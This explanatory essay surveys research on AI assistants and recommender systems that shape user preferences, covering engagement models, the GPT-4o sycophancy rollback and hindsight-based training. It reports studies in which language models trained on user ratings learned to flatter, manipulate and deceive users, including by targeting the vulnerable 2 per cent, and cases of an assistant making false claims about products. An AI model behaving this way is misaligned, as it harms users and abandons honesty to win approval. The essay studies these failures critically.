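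An assistant can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

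Their model adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A plan therefore has no single value until someone decides which θ should judge it. Two possible totals over three steps are:

Judged as she goes along: R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₁(step 2) + R_θ₂(step 3)

Judged from the start: R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + R_θ₀(step 3)

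In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first exposure at −100 and, once he believed the theories, each further one at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Scoring every exposure by his initial preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it leads the assistant to keep him one and to convert him again if he ever has doubts.

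A person's original ambition can also be a poor guide to their long-term interest. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest wish is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate each step of his new life at −10.

They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

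| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favour making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Allows any influence that she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first views or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course |
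| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the assistant leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May allow the assistant to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Makes the assistant less capable and still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
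| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Making the assistant short-sighted would solve only part of the problem. It would stop the assistant from converting Bob, because the drawbacks of the first exposure outweigh its benefits. But an assistant that ignores the future will use clickbait, which attracts people at once and loses their trust later. Planning further ahead may lead it to avoid clickbait.

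Treating θ as part of the model's description of the world would let standard methods apply, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't determine which version of the person should judge the outcome. Nor is the assistant's role in creating one version of Bob enough reason to distrust that version. The same numbers could describe a shy man whose assistant persuades him to join a choir, and who dreads the first rehearsal but then loves singing. Most people would trust the later man in that case, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

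People can sometimes say in advance how they are willing to change. Alice's first request is an example, and so is a decision to take up painting to appreciate it better. The model has no direct way to represent such wishes, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. These wishes would be valuable evidence about whether an influence is legitimate, but they can change too. Once Alice is content, she may no longer mind that her assistant soothed her worries.

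The strictest objective in the comparison, unambiguous improvement, requires every version of the person to rate the assistant's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This would stop the assistant from converting Bob, but it would also rule out persuading the shy man to join a choir if his original self would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an assistant can't do anything useful under this rule, its developers should reconsider whether to build it. They are cautiously optimistic about less strict rules because people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

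## Engagement as evidence of what users want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, learn mostly from measured engagement such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that such rankings rely on revealed preference, because they treat engaging with a post as a sign of wanting to see it.

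Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well in either case. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make its users happy, but it can fail because it mistakes consumption for enjoyment.

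### An impulsive system and a far-sighted one

Suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner. Kleinberg and colleagues model her as two decision-makers. System 1 acts on impulse, while system 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v: the average value of a video to system 2 while she is still interested
- W: the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one video takes
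- q: the probability, after each video, that system 2 is still interested
- p: the probability that a video appeals to system 1, which then starts the next one before system 2 can intervene

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They treat system 2's preferences as the woman's real ones, but that assumption may not fit the accountant, who regretted thirty years of careful planning.

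Her session has two phases. In the first, she is still interested and gains v − W from each video, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. In the second, she has had enough, but system 1 keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

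System 2 is sophisticated in the sense used for the gym-goers. Its decision accounts for the second phase in advance, so the user doesn't open the app if a visit would have negative utility.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants to watch five videos on average. As the platform makes its videos more moreish, the results are:

| p | Utility of a visit | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|
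| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | Would be −4, so she quits | 0 |

If a platform's operators could see only the last column, they would think the platform was improving until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero. As long as a visit is worth something to her, the platform can lengthen it slightly without losing her. This may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

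Engagement is a good guide for other kinds of content. Suppose p stays at 0 and the platform instead finds better videos, which raise v to 2.1 and q to 0.9. Her sessions grow from five videos to ten, and the utility of a visit rises from 5 to 11.

Moreishness and value can also rise together, since a funny video may please both systems. If v equals 2 + p, some moreishness is good for her. Her utility peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55, where she watches 6.2 videos. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches 14.5 videos and gains nothing. Removing everything moreish would also lower her utility, from its peak to 5.

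### Why session lengths are ambiguous

In two of these examples, the platform would see the woman watch ten videos on average, but her visit is worth 11 with the better videos and nothing with the most moreish ones.

The full pattern of session lengths is no more informative. Swapping p and q in the formula for session length leaves the probability of every length unchanged. If v is 4 and W is 1, a user with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 gets 15 − 1 = 14 from a visit, while a user with those two values swapped gets 6 − 4 = 2. Both watch six videos on average. More data on session lengths would never distinguish them, just as unlimited observation could not distinguish the two women with unused gym memberships.

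Long sessions can also be misleading evidence of what users want when no impulse is involved. A series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention for an hour when one short video would have taught her the same thing. In the model, this means a higher q and a lower v. With p at 0, a q of 0.9 and a v of 1.3 give ten videos and a utility of 3, compared with five videos and a utility of 5 in the original example. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best available for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest longer while giving her less value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, engagement is a reasonable target.

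### Evidence from outside the session

A platform could estimate how moreish its content is by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. If a woman says she wanted five videos and watched nine, the extra four imply that p, the measure of moreishness, is 0.8. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check where engagement is trustworthy and relying on behavioural data there. A platform should not aim to reduce unwanted viewing to zero, since a person who never opens the app has none. In the example where v equals 2 + p, a user is best off when she watches about 1.2 videos more than she meant to.

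Counting users helps as well. The woman might have a busier friend, for whom W is 1.2. With v at 2 and q at 0.8, both use the app when p is 0.5, and they watch twelve videos between them. If p rises to 0.8, the friend quits and the woman watches nine. The average session among active users would then lengthen from six videos to nine, but total viewing would fall from twelve to nine.

Changes to the app can also provide evidence of what users want. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to regain control. People who are still interested will carry on afterwards, but those who were only hooked may leave, so many departures after breaks suggest moreish content. Autoplay makes it harder for system 2 to regain control, so if it lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A wider choice of videos helps system 2 find something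 good but also gives system 1 more temptations. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering an impulse, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five will.

All these inferences depend on a designer's assumption about how a break or a thumbnail affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't come from the data alone.

### Limits that people set for themselves

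In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a randomised experiment to look for self-control problems. According to their later policy brief of the same title, the experiment ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered six major platforms. One intervention gave people a temporary incentive to use social media less. The other let them limit their own future screen time.

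The limits reduced use substantially. This suggests that many participants expected to use social media more than they wanted to, since otherwise they would have had little reason to restrict themselves. The effects of the temporary incentive persisted, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model fitted to the experiment to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

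For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these platforms, that would be 31 minutes. The estimate depends on the economic model, and because it is an overall share, it doesn't identify which minutes a particular person would rather not have spent. Still, it is far too large for a platform to ignore. By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use has causes other than self-control problems, so treating all engagement as a lapse would be equally wrong.

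Two further findings complicate the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Participants paid too little attention to habit formation, which the model leaves out by keeping p the same however much a person watches. They were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, but in the model, system 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be worth.

The second difference could make engagement maximisation more harmful than the model implies. If the woman with v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8 has a p of 0.9 but believes it is 0.8, she expects a visit to be worth 1. She therefore opens the app, watches 14 videos on average and ends up with −4. The platform's risk of losing her no longer keeps her payoff from falling below zero. She might eventually learn from bad visits that the app isn't worth opening, but until then the platform would record her as one of its most satisfied users.

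### Asking people about individual posts

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked whether they wanted the posts that the ranking algorithm chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them until the study showed them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

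People choose whom to follow, so a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a taste for angry accounts. That taste can't as easily explain a difference between the tweets the algorithm selects and the most recent tweets from the same accounts, which is why comparing the two sets matters.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. Time spent therefore made the algorithm look more successful than people's ratings did.

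The algorithm also favoured tweets whose authors expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The tweets it selected contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about them. Readers reported more sadness, anxiety and anger after reading these tweets, but also more happiness, so the algorithm seems to have selected for several kinds of strong feeling.

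To see what a feed based on stated preferences would look like, the researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person liked best. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Selecting tweets by stated preference can therefore favour the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues caution that twenty tweets is a small pool, half of which the algorithm had selected, and that people might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if a platform offered them.

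The study observed each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm may also have influenced whom they followed, which would make its effects look smaller than they are. In terms of the two-system model, asking about one tweet at a time measures something like v, the value of an item, and leaves out p. A person could want every tweet in a feed and still regret the hour she spent on it. So the small overall preference for the algorithm's tweets is compatible with the finding that people use social media more than they would like.

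### Return visits

Few users answer surveys, but a platform can observe whether each user comes back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose inferring what people value from when they return. They assume that a satisfying visit makes someone more likely to return and that this effect lasts a long time, whereas the effect of a visit that merely left them wanting more soon fades.

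Their model, a version of what statisticians call a Hawkes process, gives the rate at which a person opens the app at any moment:

rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [m × f × exp(−f × t) + u × s × exp(−s × t)]

Here t is the time since a past visit, m is how moreish that visit was, and u is how useful it was. The two effects fade at rates f and s, where f is assumed to be larger.

Suppose time is measured in days, m and u are both 0.25, f is 4 and s is 1. Right after a visit, impulse adds 1 to the rate and usefulness adds only 0.25. A day later, impulse adds 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.09. After two days, the effect of usefulness is about a hundred times as strong as that of impulse. An observer can estimate m and u separately for each kind of content from how quickly return visits decline after it.

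Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates, the user sees sufficiently varied content, and what the platform shows her does not depend on when she visited before. A real platform could easily violate the last condition, for instance by saving its most tempting posts for people who have been away.

In simulations where users behaved exactly as the model assumes, recommending content by the method's estimates of usefulness achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending it by the sum of usefulness and moreishness, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half as much, even when the two conflicted slightly. The method could not distinguish usefulness from moreishness when their effects faded at the same rate.

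The method also needed a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user, which is about 280 years of use for someone who opens an app ten times a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would make the method more practical but blur the differences between them.

A more basic difficulty is that the data can show which effect lasts longer, but not whether the lasting effect is good for the user. Treating it as good is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it fails for habits. A smoker may return to the same shop for decades, and this method would give her cigarettes a high score for usefulness. Allcott and colleagues' evidence that social media is habit-forming makes this a practical concern. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. They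 expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite studies in which usefulness and long-term retention rose together.

Engagement can also underestimate the value of content, because some useful content gives people no reason to return. A video that teaches a man to fix a dripping tap may be the most valuable thing he watches all year, but he may not need the app again until something else breaks.

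A platform that directly maximised return visits would face the original problem again. Agarwal and colleagues note that it could gain daily users by making each visit so moreish that impulse alone brought people back. To avoid this, they propose using return visits only to estimate usefulness, then recommending whatever scores highest on that estimate.

### Teaching the algorithm to stop

A user who understands how a platform learns might try to correct it herself. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses how far ahead she would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. The platform maximises listening time, which favours playing the singer's songs.

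In Shirali's model, a user accepts or rejects each recommendation using system 2, and system 1 determines how long she then listens. The platform uses what she accepts to estimate whether she belongs to the group that wants calm music or the group that wants the singer. She can therefore show which group she belongs to by turning the singer down, but she then misses a song she would have enjoyed.

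Suppose a session of calm music is worth 10 to her, a session of the singer is worth 8, and she discounts later sessions exponentially, with a factor of γ. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the platform then switches to calm music for good, she gets nothing now and 10 every time after that. Refusing is better if:

γ × 10/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

This simplifies to γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses the same condition as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than:

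value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 10 ÷ 2 = 5 sessions

A listener with a longer horizon steers the platform and takes a loss only once. If her horizon is shorter, she accepts the singer every time and loses 2 per session for as long as she uses the platform. The platform has in effect trained her to serve its goal. She has to look further ahead as the temptation gets closer in value to what she really wants. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ten sessions ahead.

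This burden depends on other listeners. The calculation applies when the platform plays the singer by default because so many people want her. If enough people want calm music and are willing to refuse the singer, the platform will start with calm music and nobody will have to make the sacrifice.

Steering is easier when the user can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that expresses disinterest. Suppose the click lowers her payoff by 1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can click and still accept the singer almost half the time, because the click is already evidence of what she wants. Her first session is then worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. If the click took less effort, the horizon would fall further, to a minimum of 3.

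These results assume that the user knows what each kind of content is worth to her and that the platform understands every group's strategy. A real platform might ignore the button or misread it. The model also assumes she has more self-control than many people do, because system 2 always decides whether to accept a recommendation and her exponential discounting rules out preference reversals. A listener with present bias might intend to refuse the singer next time but accept when the song comes on. The platform would take her acceptance as evidence that she wanted the singer all along.

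## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Shirali's music listener can show a platform what she wants only by turning down songs she likes. A chat assistant's user can often rate an answer directly, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers may use these ratings, along with comparisons by paid raters, to train later versions of the assistant. A rating is more deliberate than a click, but people usually give it before they know how the advice turns out.

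### A reassuring answer

Suppose a woman skipped her sister's birthday dinner to go to a concert. Her sister is upset, and the woman asks an assistant whether to apologise. The assistant could reassure her that she did nothing wrong and that the quarrel will pass, or it could tell her frankly that her sister has good reason to be hurt and that she should ring her.

Suppose also that apologising is worth 1 to her, while saying nothing is worth 2 if the quarrel blows over and −3 if her sister is still hurt a week later. If such quarrels blow over by themselves 30 per cent of the time, saying nothing is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5 on average.

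The reassuring answer convinces her that the chance is 90 per cent. Saying nothing then seems worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so she says nothing. The frank answer gives her the true figure, so she apologises.

| Answer | What she does | Value she expects when she rates it | Average value a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Says nothing | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Frank | Apologises | 1 | 1 |

If she rates each answer by how well she expects things to go, she will rate the reassuring one higher. According to the Bradley-Terry formula (with β = 1), 62 per cent of people like her would prefer it if asked immediately, but only 8 per cent would prefer it if they judged by the average results a week later.

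Her rating is wrong because it depends on a belief that the assistant has just changed, not because she is giving in to temptation or because her preferences change during the week. More emphatic reassurance would get an even better rating. If it raised her estimate to 99 per cent, she would expect 1.95, but the average result would still be −1.5. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

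### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

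OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights given to the training signals can reverse which answer a model learns to give. Suppose the frank answer about the sister scores 0.4 higher on the main signal, while the reassuring one scores 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.13. If they make up half, the reassuring answer scores higher by 0.05.

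OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it could reward the same flattery that training had rewarded.

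This account fits the example of the sisters, but it is limited evidence about the cause. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, and it also said the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help the woman who quarrelled with her sister, since she would be dissatisfied within a week. It might not help Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, whose assistant soothes her until she is truly satisfied with eating fast food.

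Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reported simulations of this kind of training. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

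Manipulation that targets only a few users is hard to find by sampling conversations. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 30 random conversations has a 55 per cent chance of seeing none of theirs. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in real products.

### What flattery does to people

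*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models told people they had acted rightly. Overall, the models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When people described potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when they had sent documents, the models affirmed those acts in 47 per cent of the responses that took a clear side.

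The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because a model choosing at random would have sided with about half of the posters. The models had to choose between two verdicts, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

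A comparison on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice is more informative, because human advisers affirmed the person 39 per cent of the time. The models did so considerably more often. This measure leaves out answers that took no explicit side, and the median model took a side on only 885 of the questions. However, Cheng and colleagues report that they found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in different ways.

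They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on Reddit and read an answer that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds of conversation. Afterwards they rated themselves and the assistant on seven-point scales. The effects of getting sycophantic answers instead of critical ones were:

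| Rating | Imagined dispute, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

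In every experiment, people therefore preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise. In their messages to the other person, about 75 per cent of participants who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been affirmed.

Neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI significantly reduced the effect of sycophancy on their judgments. Participants trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger when they thought the adviser was objective, and some participants described sycophantic assistants as "fair" or "honest".

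The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, though. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge having no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

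The live conversations also concerned real conflicts in which nobody had established who was at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong might reasonably have become less willing to apologise. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because the Reddit community had agreed that the person was in the wrong, but participants had less at stake in them.

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to how likely people said they were to use the assistant again when asked right after trying it. This gives reason to expect flattery to attract repeat use, but it doesn't measure how much people would come to rely on the assistant over months, or show whether they would still want to return after a week of not speaking to their sister.

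### How people rated real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

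A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, made moral judgments on her behalf, or wrote the messages in her personal relationships for her. Other language models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

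Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Milder cases were more frequent and concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

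To find out how people rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| At least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
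| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that was not her own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Well below average |

The two kinds of signs that went with low ratings often included regret. In one cluster of conversations, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so, like the woman who has just heard that her quarrel will blow over, they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

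However, the last two rows differ from the others partly because of the method. The researchers could tell that a user regretted an action only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone who has just complained is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The comparison shows that ratings can reflect a bad outcome once the user knows about it. But many people never return to the conversation to report one, so Sharma and colleagues think they have underestimated how often these harms occur.

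The high ratings in the first row don't prove that people like being harmed. Only some people choose to rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Some may have good reasons for wanting a firm opinion about a difficult partner, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human judge's on a four-level scale, but the comparison includes moderate cases and leaves out mild ones, which are only one level apart.

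Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so the study also tested a preference model, a reward model fitted to comparisons between answers. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had a language model generate 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give disempowering answers, for example because the user asks it to settle a moral question for them. For prompts, they selected the 360 conversations most likely to produce such answers. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers optimises harder for the preference model's scores.

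Harder optimisation barely changed how often the assistant gave disempowering answers. Users tended to give disempowering conversations better thumbs ratings, so the ratings alone would suggest a worse result. But the preference model didn't correct the problem either, so training with it would do little to stop an assistant that already gave such answers. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason, which may have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

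### Effects over longer periods

A rating or a single experimental session cannot show whether months of using an assistant left someone better off. Randomised trials of sustained use test this more directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or well-being.

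These results are a reason for developers not to treat approval as proof of lasting benefit. But a lack of clear benefit isn't evidence of harm, and an assistant can be useful without improving someone's general well-being, for instance by helping them fill in a tax return. To find out whether training on approval makes people worse off, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to assistants that differ only in their training, then follow the participants for long enough to see the consequences.

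Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering rose over the year they studied, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly followed the release of new Claude models. But it could also reflect changes in who gave ratings or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems, so it doesn't show that the models were getting worse.

### Asking for the rating afterwards

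One remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen what came of it. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). It has four steps:

1. A user, who may be simulated, asks the assistant for advice.
2. The user makes a decision based on the answer.
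3. A separate simulation, called a world model, produces a plausible outcome of that decision.
4. An evaluator sees the outcome, then rates the advice.

The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the rating. If V is the value of what follows to the user, the two methods reward the assistant for:

Immediate rating: expected V, according to what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight rating: expected V, according to a world model that the conversation hasn't influenced

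The assistant can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested this with an assistant in a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The assistant can see the televisions' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying a television without 8K is worth −1 to her, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying one with 8K is worth the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price she pays, so buying the cheapest one is worth 1.

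When a small language model was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. An assistant trained with RLHS correctly told the customer that none did. With RLHS, satisfaction and value rose together during training. The pattern was similar for assistants that recommended restaurants and university courses.

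They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. The participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
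| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS assistant. The other rows show that it did much better with real people, even though it was trained on a simulated customer's ratings. However, the researchers knew what counted as a good purchase because they gave each participant the requirement, as Laidlaw and colleagues gave their Minecraft players a blueprint. A good outcome is much harder to know when someone asks about her sister.

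Training in the shop also affected how the assistants behaved elsewhere. In one set of tests, average accuracy on questions designed to provoke false statements rose from 44 to 50 per cent with RLHS training and fell to 43 per cent with training on immediate ratings. The effect on sycophancy was smaller. A measure of how often the model followed the user's stated preference fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with RLHS and rose to 0.700 with immediate ratings.

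### What depends on the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model, even the assistant's own, need not give the assistant a reason to mislead anyone. However, the model's predictions must not depend on what the assistant told the user. If the model treated the reassuring answer about the sister as evidence, its estimate that the quarrel would blow over might also rise from 30 to 90 per cent, and the reassuring answer would again score higher.

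An independent world model can still be inaccurate. In the sister example, saying nothing is better than apologising only if the quarrel has more than an 80 per cent chance of blowing over. A world model that estimated the chance at 60 per cent, twice the true figure, would still favour the frank answer. An estimate of 85 per cent would train the assistant to reassure people when it shouldn't, although more emphatic reassurance would not increase its reward.

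The results also depend on how far ahead the simulation runs. A week is long enough to show the sister's hurt, but not the accountant's regret at turning down dinners and holidays for thirty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and suggest that future versions adapt to the situation.

A simulator must also predict what people do with the advice, so the difficulty of modelling their lapses arises again. Suppose an assistant tells a smoker to keep a packet in the house and rely on willpower. If the simulated smoker is resolute, she never opens the packet and rates the advice highly. If she has present bias, she opens it the next morning and rates the advice badly. The simulated customer in the shop reasoned step by step before choosing the best option. This may be a fair model of someone buying a television, but it is a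 poor model of someone quitting smoking.

Even a perfect simulation of events would not settle who should judge them. Someone who came to believe a conspiracy theory by following an assistant might still approve of its advice a year later, as most of the people with false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study seemed to. Hindsight works best when the outcome gives the person information that the assistant can't distort. It helps less if the assistant has also changed the standard she uses to judge the outcome.

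### Rules in words

Developers also write documents describing how they want their assistants to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude. Sharma and colleagues explain that training now often uses artificial examples generated from such documents, as well as human feedback. OpenAI reports that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers follow the Model Spec, whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

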